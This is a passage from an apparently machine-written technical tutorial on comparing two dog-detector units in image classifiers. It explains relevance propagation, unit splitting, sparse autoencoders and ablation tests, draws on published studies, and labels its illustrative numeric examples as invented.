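The product has a diagonal matrix for each hidden layer. Paths through max pooling also depend on the image, because only the highest value in each pooling window gets through.

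The contribution of earlier unit $i$ to unit A on image $x$ is its activation times its effect:

$$c_i(x) = x_i\,\frac{\partial u_A}{\partial x_i}$$

The contributions, plus a part from the constants, add up to unit A's pre-activation. But like gradients, the contributions miss the effect of an input that has switched a hidden unit off. If a wheel has switched one off, tracing a copy of the photograph without the wheel would reveal this.

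### Concept Relevance Propagation

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, describe a way to trace a classifier's output back to the pixels through one chosen unit. It builds on an older method, layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the score of an output and divides it among the units of the layer below, then among the units below those, and so on. If input $i$ contributes $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ to unit $j$'s sum $z_j$, it receives the share

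$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

of that unit's relevance $R_j$. Adding up the shares that an input receives from all the units above it gives the input's own relevance. Apart from the constants, the total stays the same from layer to layer.

Concept Relevance Propagation adds a filter:

1. Run the photograph through the network and store all the activations.
2. Choose an output, such as "beagle", and assign its score as the starting relevance.
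3. Pass the relevance back to the layer that contains unit A.
4. Set the relevance of every other channel in that layer to zero.
5. Pass the rest back to the pixels.

The resulting map shows which parts of the photograph affected the "beagle" score through unit A. Its values add up to the unit's total contribution to the score, which can be negative. An ordinary relevance map is hard to interpret because it adds together the maps for all units. For a photograph of a northern flicker, a woodpecker, the ordinary map mainly highlighted the head. The separate maps showed a "red spot" channel and a "black eyes" channel at the head and two "dots" channels on the torso, and the dotted texture contributed most.

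Dividing by $z_j$ can produce very large relevance values when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If two inputs contribute 3.0 and −2.9, their sum is 0.1, so they receive 30 and −29 times the unit's relevance. Practical versions modify the rule for different types of layer, and a comparison of units A and B should use the same rules for both.

**Breaking a unit into earlier units.** We can stop tracing relevance one layer below unit A, instead of continuing to the pixels, and add up the relevance that each channel there receives from it. Repeating this for the most important channels produces a graph of the units that contributed to the response. Achtibat and colleagues did this for channel 102 in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16, which they labelled "animal on branch". On a photograph of a bee-eater, a colourful bird, the channel's relevance came from channels for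 horizontal wood, knobbly brown textures, colourful feathers and colourful threads. On another photograph, it might come from other channels.

**Relevance Maximization.** The most activating photographs may not be the ones on which a unit matters most to the output. Relevance Maximization ranks photographs by

$$T(x) = \sum_p R_p(x \mid y)$$

where $R_p(x \mid y)$ is the unit's relevance at position $p$ for output $y$. Each output therefore has its own ranking. The photographs that most activated one group of VGG-16 channels seemed to show white strokes in general, while the most relevant ones showed white strokes in written characters. One channel in the group, 361, helped the network recognise safes, whistles, mops and screws by the faint watermarks on many of their photographs. It also responded to a puma's whiskers and to spider webs, where white strokes are a legitimate clue. For units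 A and B, a separate ranking for each breed might show that unit A contributes to "beagle" through ears and to "Dalmatian" through spots.

To check whether relevance reflects what the network uses, the researchers switched off channels in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16, starting with the most relevant. On average, switching off 14 of the 512 channels reduced the network's confidence by 85%. They also tested whether people could use the explanations to tell if a black border around a photograph had influenced a classifier. With Concept Relevance Propagation, participants recognised 89% of the cases where the border had influenced the classifier and 73% of those where it hadn't. The best of four other methods scored 75% and 53%. Participants nevertheless rated the explanations from Concept Relevance Propagation as the least clear.

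### Similar units with different roles

Units that respond to the same things can have opposite effects on the output. Achtibat and colleagues found an example by grouping similar units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 and tracing what each contributed.

They measured similarity on each unit's own reference images. Let $S_A$ and $S_B$ be the $k$ reference images for each unit, and let $a(x)$ and $b(x)$ be the two activation maps for image $x$, written as lists of numbers. Their measure is

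$$\rho_{AB} = \frac{1}{2k}\left[\sum_{x \in S_A} \cos\big(a(x), b(x)\big) + \sum_{x \in S_B} \cos\big(a(x), b(x)\big)\right]$$

It lies between 0 and 1 because activations can't be negative after ReLU. A high value means the units tend to respond at the same positions on the images that activate either unit most strongly.

One group of units responded to keys, round buttons, dials and roof shingles. Someone simplifying the network might merge them into a single "button" concept. The researchers looked more closely at four of them, using photographs of a remote control and a laptop. On each photograph the four activation maps were partly alike, but the contributions to the correct class were not:

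| Unit | Main reference images | Contribution to "remote control" | Contribution to "laptop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 94 | Round buttons and dials | Positive | Negative |
| 357 | Keyboard keys | Negative | Positive |
| 446 | Round and angular keys | None | None or slightly negative |

Units 7 and 94 were evidence for a remote control and against a laptop, and unit 357 had the opposite effect. Unit 446 hardly affected either class but was highly relevant for "typewriter keyboard". Merging the four units would combine evidence for a laptop with evidence against one. Similarly, two highly correlated dog units could push the network towards different breeds.

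The researchers illustrate this with example photographs but don't report how often the signs hold. For units A and B, computing the contributions on all 50 validation photographs of each breed would show whether a difference is consistent.

They found a group of dog units in the same layer, all of which respond to legs. From the reference images, they described the units by coat:

| | Long fur | Short fur |
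|---|---|---|
| Light fur | 328 | 282 |
| Dark fur | 139 | 359 |

These descriptions didn't predict the units' contributions very well. For a brown, long-haired dog, we would expect unit 139 to contribute most, but the paper names units 282 and 359, both supposedly for short fur. For a light, short-haired dog, it names 282, as expected, and 328, which is supposedly for long fur. Two photographs aren't enough to establish what the units do, but the mismatch is a good reason to check such descriptions against contributions before relying on them.

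Another group in this layer began with a unit for cat faces and fur. Progressively less similar units responded to flat-faced cats and pugs, dark dots on round shapes, and almost uniformly coloured objects. A chain of similar units can therefore connect two that have little in common, so A and B can belong to the same group without being alike.

### Tracing units A and B on the same photograph

To find out what caused the two responses, we can start the backward pass at the units themselves instead of at a class:

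1. Choose photographs on which both units respond strongly, as well as disagreement images in both directions.
2. Find the position where each unit responds most, and compute the contributions of all earlier channels to its pre-activation there.
3. Add up each channel's contributions over positions, and divide by the unit's standard deviation on dog photographs to put both units on one scale.
4. Subtract unit B's contributions from unit A's.
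5. Repeat for many photographs, and keep the differences that recur.

The numbers in this table are invented. The photograph shows a beagle, and the row for everything else includes the constants.

| Earlier channel | Contribution to A | Contribution to B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Floppy ear | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Snout | 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| Grass | 0 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
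| Everything else | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Standardised pre-activation | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |

The units respond equally to this beagle, but unit A does so mainly because of the ear and unit B because of the snout and eye. Tracing the causes can therefore distinguish the units even on a photograph where their responses are equal. The grass is also worth checking, since unit B might respond less to the same dog indoors.

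Both units should be traced back to the same earlier layer. A trace to the layer just below may end in channels that are hard to interpret, while a longer trace passes through more ReLUs, any of which could switch on or off if the image changed. If two nearly identical photographs of the same dog give very different contributions, the explanation is fragile.

**Contributions to the output.** Two units can also differ in how their responses affect the breed scores. Looking at one score can mislead, because a unit may raise the scores of all dogs. In an invented example, unit A adds 2.0 to the "beagle" score and 1.9 to "basset", while unit B adds 0.6 to "beagle" and −0.4 to "basset". Unit A adds more to "beagle", but it raises "beagle" relative to "basset" by only 0.1, compared with 1.0 for unit B. Starting the backward pass with 1 at "beagle" and −1 at "basset" gives these differences directly.

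**Following a response forwards.** The same comparison can start at the units and follow their effects through later layers. In 2025, Kwon, Lee and Choi, in *Granular Concept Circuits*, introduced a method that does this automatically for a given photograph:

1. Select units whose activation on the photograph is in their top 1% over all images. Each one is the starting point of a circuit.
2. Set the starting unit to zero and measure how far the activation of each unit in the next layer falls.
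3. Compare the images that most activate the starting unit with those that most activate each later unit. If these sets are $S_1$ and $S_2$, the overlap is $|S_1 \cap S_2| / |S_1|$.
4. Connect the starting unit to the later units for which both the fall and the overlap exceed a threshold.
5. Repeat from the newly connected units until there are no more connections.

This produces several circuits for one photograph. A picture of a scoreboard gave 17, including one for the sky, one for flags and one for a clock.

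Kwon and colleagues tested the circuits on 100 ImageNet photographs and four convolutional networks. Removing the units in the circuits lowered the average score of the network's output from about 18 by 8.6 points. Removing the same number of random units lowered it by 2.35 points, and removing the same number from outside the circuits lowered it by less than 2. In a study with 33 participants, more than 90% found the connections appropriate.

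They also used the circuits to examine why a ResNet-50 misclassified a schipperke, a small black dog, as a soccer ball. Switching off a circuit related to soccer balls raised the "schipperke" score, and so did doubling the activations in a circuit related to schipperkes.

Building one circuit from unit A and another from unit B on the same dog photograph would show which later units each supports. The method ignores any later unit whose activation rises when the starting unit is removed, so it leaves out inhibition, which is an important part of the circuit for left-facing and right-facing heads. The overlap requirement can also remove real connections. If a unit for left-facing heads feeds one for heads facing either way, perhaps only half of their top images will match. A dog unit and a car unit would share almost no top images, even if the network used the dog unit to recognise cars.

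### When a dog detector also responds to cars

Olah and colleagues found such a use of dog detectors in InceptionV1. Layer mixed4c has a unit that detects cars from wheels and windows. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several units that seem to be mainly dog detectors, rather than giving it a unit of its own. They call this superposition, which means storing more features than a layer has units. They believe it saves units for more important tasks and works because cars and dogs rarely appear together.

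In this invented example, two units store three features. Later units can still tell the features apart by combining A and B.

| Image | A | B | Floppy-ear unit: ReLU(A − B) | Prick-ear unit: ReLU(B − A) | Car unit: ReLU(A + B − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floppy-eared dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Prick-eared dog | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both dogs in one receptive field | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

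The method fails when both kinds of dog appear in one receptive field, because their combined activations are the same as those for a car. If this is rare in the training images, the saving may be worth the occasional error.

Two dog detectors can therefore differ in how much of the car feature they carry, and one may carry none. Photographs of dogs won't show this difference, but it's easy to test for by running car photographs through the network and tracing the responses of A and B back to the car unit in mixed4c.

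If unit A does respond to cars, that may not be an accident. The network had a separate car unit and then mixed its signal into dog detectors, which suggests to Olah and colleagues that such mixtures are in some sense deliberate. Their evidence is one feature in one network, and they don't say how many dog detectors carry the car signal or how strongly.

### Splitting a unit by the causes of its responses

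An average over all of unit A's images would mix the causes of its dog responses with those of its car responses. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, separate them by grouping images according to the earlier units responsible:

1. Take the 100 images that most activate the unit.
2. For each image, calculate the contribution of every unit in the layer below, as its activation times the gradient.
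3. Sort these lists of contributions into groups with k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each list to the nearest group average.
4. Treat each group as a separate "virtual" unit, and assign any new image to the group with the nearest average.

For example, unit A's dog photographs might have average contributions of 0.9 from a snout unit, 0.6 from a fur unit and 0 from the wheel and window units. Its car photographs might average 0.8 from the wheel unit, 0.7 from the window unit and 0 from the snout and fur units. A new photograph with contributions of 0.7 from the snout unit, 0.5 from the fur unit and 0.1 from the wheel unit would go into the dog group.

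PURE was applied to the layer before the classifier in three sizes of ResNet. It split one unit into a "hairy dog" feature and a "maze" feature, and another into features for dog faces and horizontal lines of text. In ResNet-50, a few hundred of the 2,048 units had clearly separate groups of images, while most seemed to have a single meaning.

To test the groups, Dreyer and colleagues cropped each image to the part that activated the unit and used CLIP to measure how similar the crops were. Crops within a group should be similar, and crops from different groups dissimilar. PURE did better than grouping images by all the activations in the unit's own layer, and almost as well as grouping the crops with DINOv2, a large vision model. The ranking was the same for all three networks and for two to five groups.

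Activations did worse because they reflect everything in the photograph. One unit, for instance, responded to vegetation on the horizon, but its photographs also contained airplanes and boats. Grouping by activations separated images that differed in these objects, even though the objects didn't affect the unit. Contributions are specific to the unit, so the objects have little effect on them.

But CLIP isn't always more reliable. One unit responded to triangular shapes, which occur in both toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP separated the dogs from the windmills, but the network seemed to treat the triangles in both as the same feature. If unit A responded to triangles, describing it as "prick-eared dogs and toy windmills" would wrongly suggest that it detects two different features.

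PURE can split a dog detector that has only one meaning, because k-means always returns the number of groups we ask for. Photographs from the same class can also have such similar contributions that they form their own group, which could divide a general dog unit by breed. PURE can also miss a weak second meaning if it doesn't appear in the top 100 images. If unit A responds moderately to cars and strongly to dogs, all 100 may show dogs. Sampling from the whole activation range, as in the earlier comparison of photographs, would help.

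If units A and B are in the same layer, the contributions to both come from the same earlier units, so we can compare the average of A's dog group directly with the average of B's. If the two averages are nearly the same and only A has a car group, the units probably detect dogs in the same way and differ in their response to cars.

### Splitting a unit by rewriting its weights

PURE assigns images to virtual units but doesn't add units to the network, so we can't easily make an optimised image for just the dog part of unit A. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) solve this by replacing a channel with new ones that have their own weights.

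The first step is to find channels that are relevant to more than one class. A channel counts as relevant to a class if it supplies over 3% of the layer's relevance on at least 75% of that class's training images. The next step is to average the contributions of the earlier channels separately for each of two such classes. If the cosine similarity of the two averages is below 0.5, the channel is treated as polysemantic.

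This last step is important for dog units. A unit that helps to recognise beagles and bassets is relevant to two classes, but it may respond to the same floppy ears in both. The contributions from earlier channels would then be similar, and the method would not split the unit. The researchers chose 0.5 as the threshold because almost all pairs of classes below it were unrelated in WordNet, a database of word meanings.

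To split a channel, they sort its input weights into those that matter mainly for the first class, those that matter mainly for the second, and the rest. Let $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_0$ be the sums that these three sets of weights contribute on an image. They create one channel that computes $s_1 + s_0$, one that computes $s_2 + s_0$ and a third that computes $s_0$. Subtracting the third avoids counting the shared part twice:

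$$(s_1 + s_0) + (s_2 + s_0) - s_0 = s_1 + s_2 + s_0$$

The result is the original sum, so the network's output stays the same.

Channel 1660 of a ResNet-50 responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers, and its two average contributions have a similarity of 0.47. After the split, one new channel responded to the clocks and the other to the cauliflowers. Hesse and colleagues then measured all the polysemantic channels they had found in the layer. The table gives the average activation as a percentage of the original channel's.

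| Images | Channel for the first class | Channel for the second class |
|---|---|---|
| First class | 114% | −9% |
| Second class | −21% | 125% |

Optimised images of the new channels were clearer than those of the originals, although the clock channel's image still contained a little cauliflower.

If unit A responded to beagles and sports cars, this method could produce a beagle channel to compare with unit B. But it depends on class labels, so it can't separate two meanings that occur in the same class, such as ears and collars. It has been tested only in the last convolutional layer, with thresholds the researchers chose by hand. They expect it to work less well in earlier layers, where features correspond less closely to classes.

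### Whether to compare units at all

If units often combine several features, "What distinguishes unit A from unit B?" may have no short answer. It could be better to compare the features themselves, which need not correspond to single units. A sparse autoencoder looks for such features. With $f_k$ for the activation of feature $k$ and $D_{A,k}$ for the strength of that feature in unit A, it approximates the unit's activation as

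$$a_A \approx b_A + \sum_k D_{A,k}\, f_k$$

The difference between two units in the same layer is then

$$a_A - a_B \approx (b_A - b_B) + \sum_k (D_{A,k} - D_{B,k})\, f_k$$

This is similar to subtracting input weights, but it describes the units by what they represent rather than by their inputs. In the invented table below, the constants are equal.

| Feature | Strength in A | Strength in B | Contribution to A − B when the feature is at 2.0 |
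|---|---|---|---|
| Floppy-eared dog | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| Left-facing head | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Car | 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 |

The units differ in their response to floppy ears and cars but not in their response to left-facing heads.

Bozoukov, whose study of InceptionV1's branches was discussed earlier, used autoencoders that each have 16 times as many features as its layer has channels, or 8,192 features for mixed4b. Only the 32 most active features can contribute at any position.

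In mixed4b, the features in the 5×5 branch were mostly the pose features already described. In mixed4c, these were mixed with general animal features, and in mixed4d and mixed4e the branch's features seemed specific to particular species. This suggests looking first for a difference in pose if A and B are in mixed4b, and in species or breed if they are in mixed4e.

Bozoukov also traced a circuit through three of these layers. Features for left-facing and right-facing animals in mixed4b led to an animal-face feature in mixed4c, which led to features for fluffy white dogs and dogs' legs in mixed4d. The first step resembles how single units combine left-facing and right-facing dog heads in the circuit that Olah and colleagues found. To find each connection, he removed the activations most closely related to a feature, found which activations in the next layer changed most, and matched them to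 the feature with the most similar direction. That match is approximate, and the circuit is a single example.

**Features in vision transformers.** In a larger study, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), Kim, Kim and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of three vision transformers and labelled about 6,600 features by hand. Raters who didn't know which was which judged features easier to interpret than single units in every layer. Sixteen participants who weren't experts also found features easier to interpret. Features in early layers mostly responded to colours and lines, and those in later layers responded to objects and their parts. One in the sixth layer responded to the foreheads of various animals.

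The researchers then built circuits, starting with the features that most affected the correct class and working backwards to the earlier features that most affected those. They kept only the circuit and measured how much of the class score remained, on a scale where the whole network scores 100%. The table gives averages over circuits of different sizes and 1,500 ImageNet photographs.

| Transformer | Circuits of single units | Circuits of features |
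|---|---|---|
| Trained on image labels | 61.4% | 94.1% |
| DINOv2 | 42.8% | 85.1% |
| CLIP | 32.4% | 82.3% |

A small set of features accounted for much more of the output than a small set of units. The advantage may be smaller in InceptionV1, because units in convolutional networks tend to be less polysemantic than those in transformers. The circuits can also include an error term, which contains whatever the autoencoder failed to reproduce. A circuit that relies on this term can recover the score without explaining it.

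The same method can trace a single feature instead of a class score. Kim and colleagues used it on a feature for curves and found that the network builds it from colour contrasts, lines and simpler curves, much as InceptionV1 does. Tracing two dog features this way would correspond to tracing units A and B. However, the method averages each feature over all positions in the image, so it couldn't distinguish a feature that responds only to eyes above a snout from one that responds to eyes and a snout in any arrangement.

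Features also have the disadvantage of coming from a second model that only approximates the network, whereas units are part of the network itself. Kim and colleagues accepted autoencoders that left up to 15% of a layer's variance unexplained. If A and B correlate at 0.95, their difference is small enough to lie mostly within that unexplained part. It's therefore best to measure how well the autoencoder reproduces A − B on dog photographs before using its features to explain it. Tracing the two units directly is more reliable if the autoencoder reproduces the difference poorly. If the reproduction is good and a few features account for most of the difference, those features describe it better than a single label for each unit.

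## Testing the difference by changing the network

Units A and B may respond to different things, and the network may use their responses differently, but neither difference implies the other. For example, the "button" units in VGG-16 responded to similar objects but supported different classes, while two units that respond to different ears could both raise the score of every dog breed. Photographs, optimised images and input weights mostly show what the units respond to. To find out how the network uses them, we can compare their output weights, then remove each unit and see which images the network gets wrong.

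### Comparing output weights

A unit's output weights are the numbers by which units in the next layer multiply its activation. Their scale is as arbitrary as that of the input weights, so it helps to multiply each one by the standard deviation of the unit's activation on dog photographs. The result is the effect of a typical change in the unit. These values are invented:

| Unit in the next layer | Effect of A | Effect of B |
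|---|---|---|
| Left-facing head with neck | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| Right-facing head with neck | −0.5 | 0.9 |
| Dog body | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Units A and B support the body unit equally, but they have opposite effects on the two head units.

If the next layer produces the class scores, it's best to subtract each unit's average effect over the dog breeds, which leaves only the differences between breeds.

For units further from the output, these weights cover only the first step. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each channel of a ResNet-50 raised or lowered the highest class score on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. A channel could be highly active and still lower the score. In earlier layers, channels with large positive contributions also tended to have large negative ones, and this tendency weakened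 with depth. An early dog unit could therefore have an average contribution near zero even though it strongly affects the score, so it makes sense to average the positive and negative contributions separately.

**Swapping the outputs.** Another possible test is to exchange the activations of A and B before the next layer reads them. Let $a$ and $b$ be the activations, each divided by its standard deviation, and let $v_A$ and $v_B$ be the rescaled output weights to one later unit. The swap changes that unit's pre-activation by

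$$(v_A b + v_B a) - (v_A a + v_B b) = (v_A - v_B)(b - a)$$

The swap has no effect if the two units respond alike or if the later unit uses them alike. A large drop in accuracy after the swap would mean that the units differ in both ways, but it wouldn't show what the differences are.

### The two-by-two test

Ablating a unit means replacing its output with a fixed value, usually zero, at every position. Suppose we think that the network uses unit A for left-facing dogs and unit B for right-facing dogs. We can ablate each unit in turn and measure how often the network names the right breed. These accuracies are invented:

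| | Left-facing dogs | Right-facing dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 80% | 80% |
| Without A | 66% | 79% |
| Without B | 79% | 67% |

Without A, the network does 13 points better on right-facing dogs than on left-facing ones. Without B, it does 12 points worse. The interaction is the difference between these two numbers:

$$(79 - 66) - (67 - 79) = 13 + 12 = 25 \text{ points}$$

The 14-point drop on left-facing dogs after removing A is weaker evidence on its own. Unit A might matter for all dogs, or left-facing dogs might be harder to recognize, so that removing almost any dog unit would lower performance on them more. Comparing the drop with the one on right-facing dogs controls for the first possibility, and comparing it with the drop from removing B controls for the second.

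The reversal also makes the result less dependent on how we measure performance. If removing either A or B hurt left-facing dogs more, but by different amounts, the interaction might disappear when we measured class scores instead of accuracy. But the network is more accurate on right-facing dogs than left-facing ones when A is removed, and the opposite is true when B is removed. Any rescaling of accuracy that keeps larger values larger would preserve this reversal.

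If each photograph is used once as it is and once mirrored, both columns contain the same dogs. With 2,000 profile photographs, the standard error of the interaction would be about 2 points if the four accuracies were independent. They aren't quite independent, because the same photographs appear in every cell, so it's better to bootstrap over photographs and keep each one with its mirrored copy.

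One published result corresponds to part of this table. Olah's slides report that removing a right-facing head-and-neck unit from InceptionV1 caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. This fits the account of separate left-facing and right-facing pathways, but the slides give no figures. They also don't report how the network then classified left-facing animals, or the effect of removing the matching left-facing unit.

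### Why overall accuracy can hide the effect

Some early ablation results seemed to suggest that units like A and B hardly matter. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured each unit's class selectivity as

$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{other}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{other}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation on its preferred class and $\mu_{\text{other}}$ is its average on all other classes. They then ablated units and recorded the damage to overall performance. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Removing selective units from an ImageNet ResNet did no more damage than removing others.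 Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units, or the images that best activate them, may be misleading.

But overall accuracy is a poor measure of a unit that affects only a few classes. In the invented example, removing unit A lowers accuracy by 14 points on left-facing dogs and 1 point on right-facing dogs. If dogs make up 12% of the test images and face each way equally often, overall accuracy falls by only 0.9 points.

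Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, answered the objection by measuring accuracy on each class separately. Removing a unit that detects beds from an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy by over 10 points on at least one class. Removing more selective units tended to do more damage to the worst-affected class, even though selectivity didn't predict more damage to overall accuracy.

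The largest of 365 drops will be above zero partly by chance. The researchers' comparison with random directions helps account for this. They rotated the layer's activations at random, set one coordinate to zero and rotated back, which removes a mixture of units instead of a single unit. These mixtures did less damage to their worst-affected class than real units did, even though picking the largest drop inflates both results.

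Bau and colleagues ran a larger version of the experiment on the last convolutional layer of their VGG-16 scene classifier:

1. Set one unit to zero, without retraining, and measure how well the network separates one class from all the others. Half of the test weight goes to the class, so guessing gives 50%.
2. Repeat for all 512 units and rank them by the damage, using training images.
3. Remove the most important units together and measure the damage on separate validation images.

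For "ski resort", the four most important units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units removed | "Ski resort" accuracy | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The results for the other classes were similar. Removing the 20 most important units for a class lowered its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 instead lowered it by only 3.6 points. So the results of Morcos and colleagues are compatible with specialised units, as long as we don't expect one unit to have a large effect on the average accuracy over all classes.

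We also can't assume that removing a unit hurts the class it responds to most. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) cites earlier work in which removing a class-selective unit sometimes lowered accuracy on a different class, while accuracy on other classes rose enough to leave overall accuracy unchanged.

Recent work suggests that contributions predict the effects of an ablation better than activations do. Melander and colleagues grouped the channels of a ResNet-50 by how they contribute together to its output. Removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two groups most closely related to the class "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Across classes, removing channels chosen by contribution did more targeted damage than removing channels chosen by activation. This is a reason to calculate the contributions of units A and B first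 and use them to predict the table of accuracies.

### A two-way difference between groups of units

The closest published case to the two-by-two test compares groups of units. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, used an AlexNet trained on ImageNet photographs without labels. They identified units selective for faces, bodies, scenes or written words, and trained a classifier on the network's last features. Then they set all the units of one kind to zero in every layer and measured top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose true class is among the network's five best guesses.

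Removing the face units lowered accuracy by an average of 53.2 points on the ten categories it hurt most. Removing the scene units raised accuracy on those same categories by 2.4 points. The researchers report similar patterns for the other kinds of unit. They chose the ten categories using one set of images and measured the change in accuracy on another. Removing equal numbers of randomly chosen units produced no meaningful variation between categories.

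Several dog breeds were among the categories whose recognition worsened most when the face units were removed. A unit that seems to detect human faces may therefore also help to recognise dogs, so labelling it a human face detector could mislead.

Prince and colleagues also listed the change in accuracy for all 1,000 categories after each removal and correlated the lists. The average correlation between two kinds of unit was 0.02. The same calculation over 118 breeds would show whether A and B matter for the same dogs. But we should expect smaller effects from removing single units, especially when both are dog detectors.

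### Editing the weights

We can test an explanation based on input weights by changing those weights. In the earlier example, both units have the same weight on fur, but unit A favours left-facing heads and unit B favours right-facing ones. Mirroring the photograph swaps the activations of the two head channels. The table shows invented pre-activations before and after three edits.

| Edit | A, dog facing left | A, dog facing right | B, dog facing left | B, dog facing right |
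|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.32 | −0.02 | −0.02 | 2.32 |
| Set the head weights to zero | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Hold the head inputs at their mean | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Exchange the head weights | −0.02 | 2.32 | 2.32 | −0.02 |

Setting the weights to zero removes the preference for a direction, but it also lowers each unit's average from 1.15 to 0.60. Holding the inputs at their mean removes the preference without changing the average. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) makes a similar argument about ablating single connections in a language model. Zero can be a highly unusual value that acts as a strong signal itself, whereas the mean is the best general estimate when the true value is unavailable.

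Exchanging the weights is a proposed test with no published case for comparison. Both units must read the same channels. Unit B's weights should be multiplied by $s_A/s_B$ before they go into unit A, and unit A's weights by $s_B/s_A$ before they go into unit B. In real units, the other weights also differ, so the exchange might reverse the preference only partly. The part that does not reverse measures what the explanation has left out.

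The test is whether the units lose or exchange their preferences on new images, such as rendered heads and held-out disagreement images, and whether later units and breed scores change as predicted. The immediate change in pre-activation can't serve as a test, because removing a weight $w_i$ always changes the sum by $-w_i x_i$. If the "left-facing head" channel actually responds to something else that was common in the first set of photographs, the edit may have little effect on the tuning curves.

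It's important to write down the predictions before making the edit, and to edit other weights of the same size as a control. Kwon and colleagues found some evidence that ranked connections matter in vision networks. Performance fell consistently when they removed connections from their circuits, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and improved when they added them back.

In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Žukowska et al. (2026) intervene on connections between the components of vision transformers instead of on whole components. They make a second version of each photograph by cutting out the object that identifies the class and filling the gap with an image generator. Connections in the proposed circuit carry activations from the original, and all others carry activations from the altered version. For units A and B, replacing only the ears in this way and applying the altered activations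 to one connection at a time would show which connections carry information about ears.

### When other units compensate

A unit can be important in normal operation even if removing it does little damage. In the invented circuit for left-facing and right-facing heads, for example, the last unit's response to the "mostly left" image comes entirely through the left pathway. If we remove the first left-facing unit, the right pathway is no longer inhibited. The right pathway's response of 0.6 then passes through unchanged, so the last unit's response falls only from 0.65 to 0.60.

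Language models provide clearer measurements of redundancy. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) studies six neurons associated with using "an" before a vowel. The researchers switched off most other neurons in the same layers and measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original, where 0 means no change. With all six neurons left on, the change was 0.06. Switching off any one of them gave 0.06 to 0.07, so testing them one at a time would have suggested that none mattered, but switching off all six gave 4.56.

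The amount of redundancy varies between models. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examines attention heads that make models answer from prior knowledge when it conflicts with an image. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing a group of 21 heads changed many answers, and in 85.5% of those cases, removing any one of the heads would not have changed the answer. The figure for PaliGemma 3B was 35.3%. Removing single heads still reduced the prior answer's score margin, so the margin between the correct breed and its closest rival is worth recording as well as accuracy.

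To find out whether A and B compensate for each other, we can remove both. If $D_A$, $D_B$ and $D_{AB}$ are the drops in accuracy from removing A, B and both, the extra damage is

$$D_{AB} - D_A - D_B$$

Suppose removing either unit lowers accuracy on dogs in profile by 2 points, and removing both lowers it by 18. That is 14 points more than the two separate drops combined, so each unit can largely replace the other for those dogs. If removing both has no effect either, other units may be compensating, and the next step is to remove all the units that seem to respond to left-facing heads.

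Retraining after an ablation allows still more compensation. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) includes experiments that remove neurons and retrain the rest. Such experiments can show whether a network could learn to work without certain neurons, but we want to know what A and B do in the network as it is.

### What to put in the unit's place

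A unit set to zero may still carry information. Hesse and colleagues found that some concepts suppress units in vision networks. If cat faces suppress unit A, setting A to zero on a dog photograph might have the same effect on later layers as a cat face in the picture. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral, and repeats its main experiments on language models using the mean instead.

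In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, Morcos and colleagues found that replacing a channel's activations with their mean did significantly more damage than replacing them with zero. This may be because a selective ReLU unit outputs zero on most images and is seldom close to its mean.

Resample ablation replaces the unit's activations with its activations from another image. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of compensation in language models, calls this probably the most principled choice because those activations occur naturally. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead uses a constant chosen to keep the model's error as low as possible. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the chosen images. If all of those images show dogs, the replacement still indicates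 that a dog is present.

The choice can change the result of the two-by-two test. In an invented example, unit A averages 3.5 on left-facing dogs, 0.5 on right-facing dogs and 0 on everything else, and dogs make up 12% of the photographs.

| Replacement for A | Change on left-facing dogs | Change on right-facing dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −3.5 | −0.5 |
| Mean over all photographs (0.24) | −3.26 | −0.26 |
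| Mean over dog photographs (2.0) | −1.5 | +1.5 |
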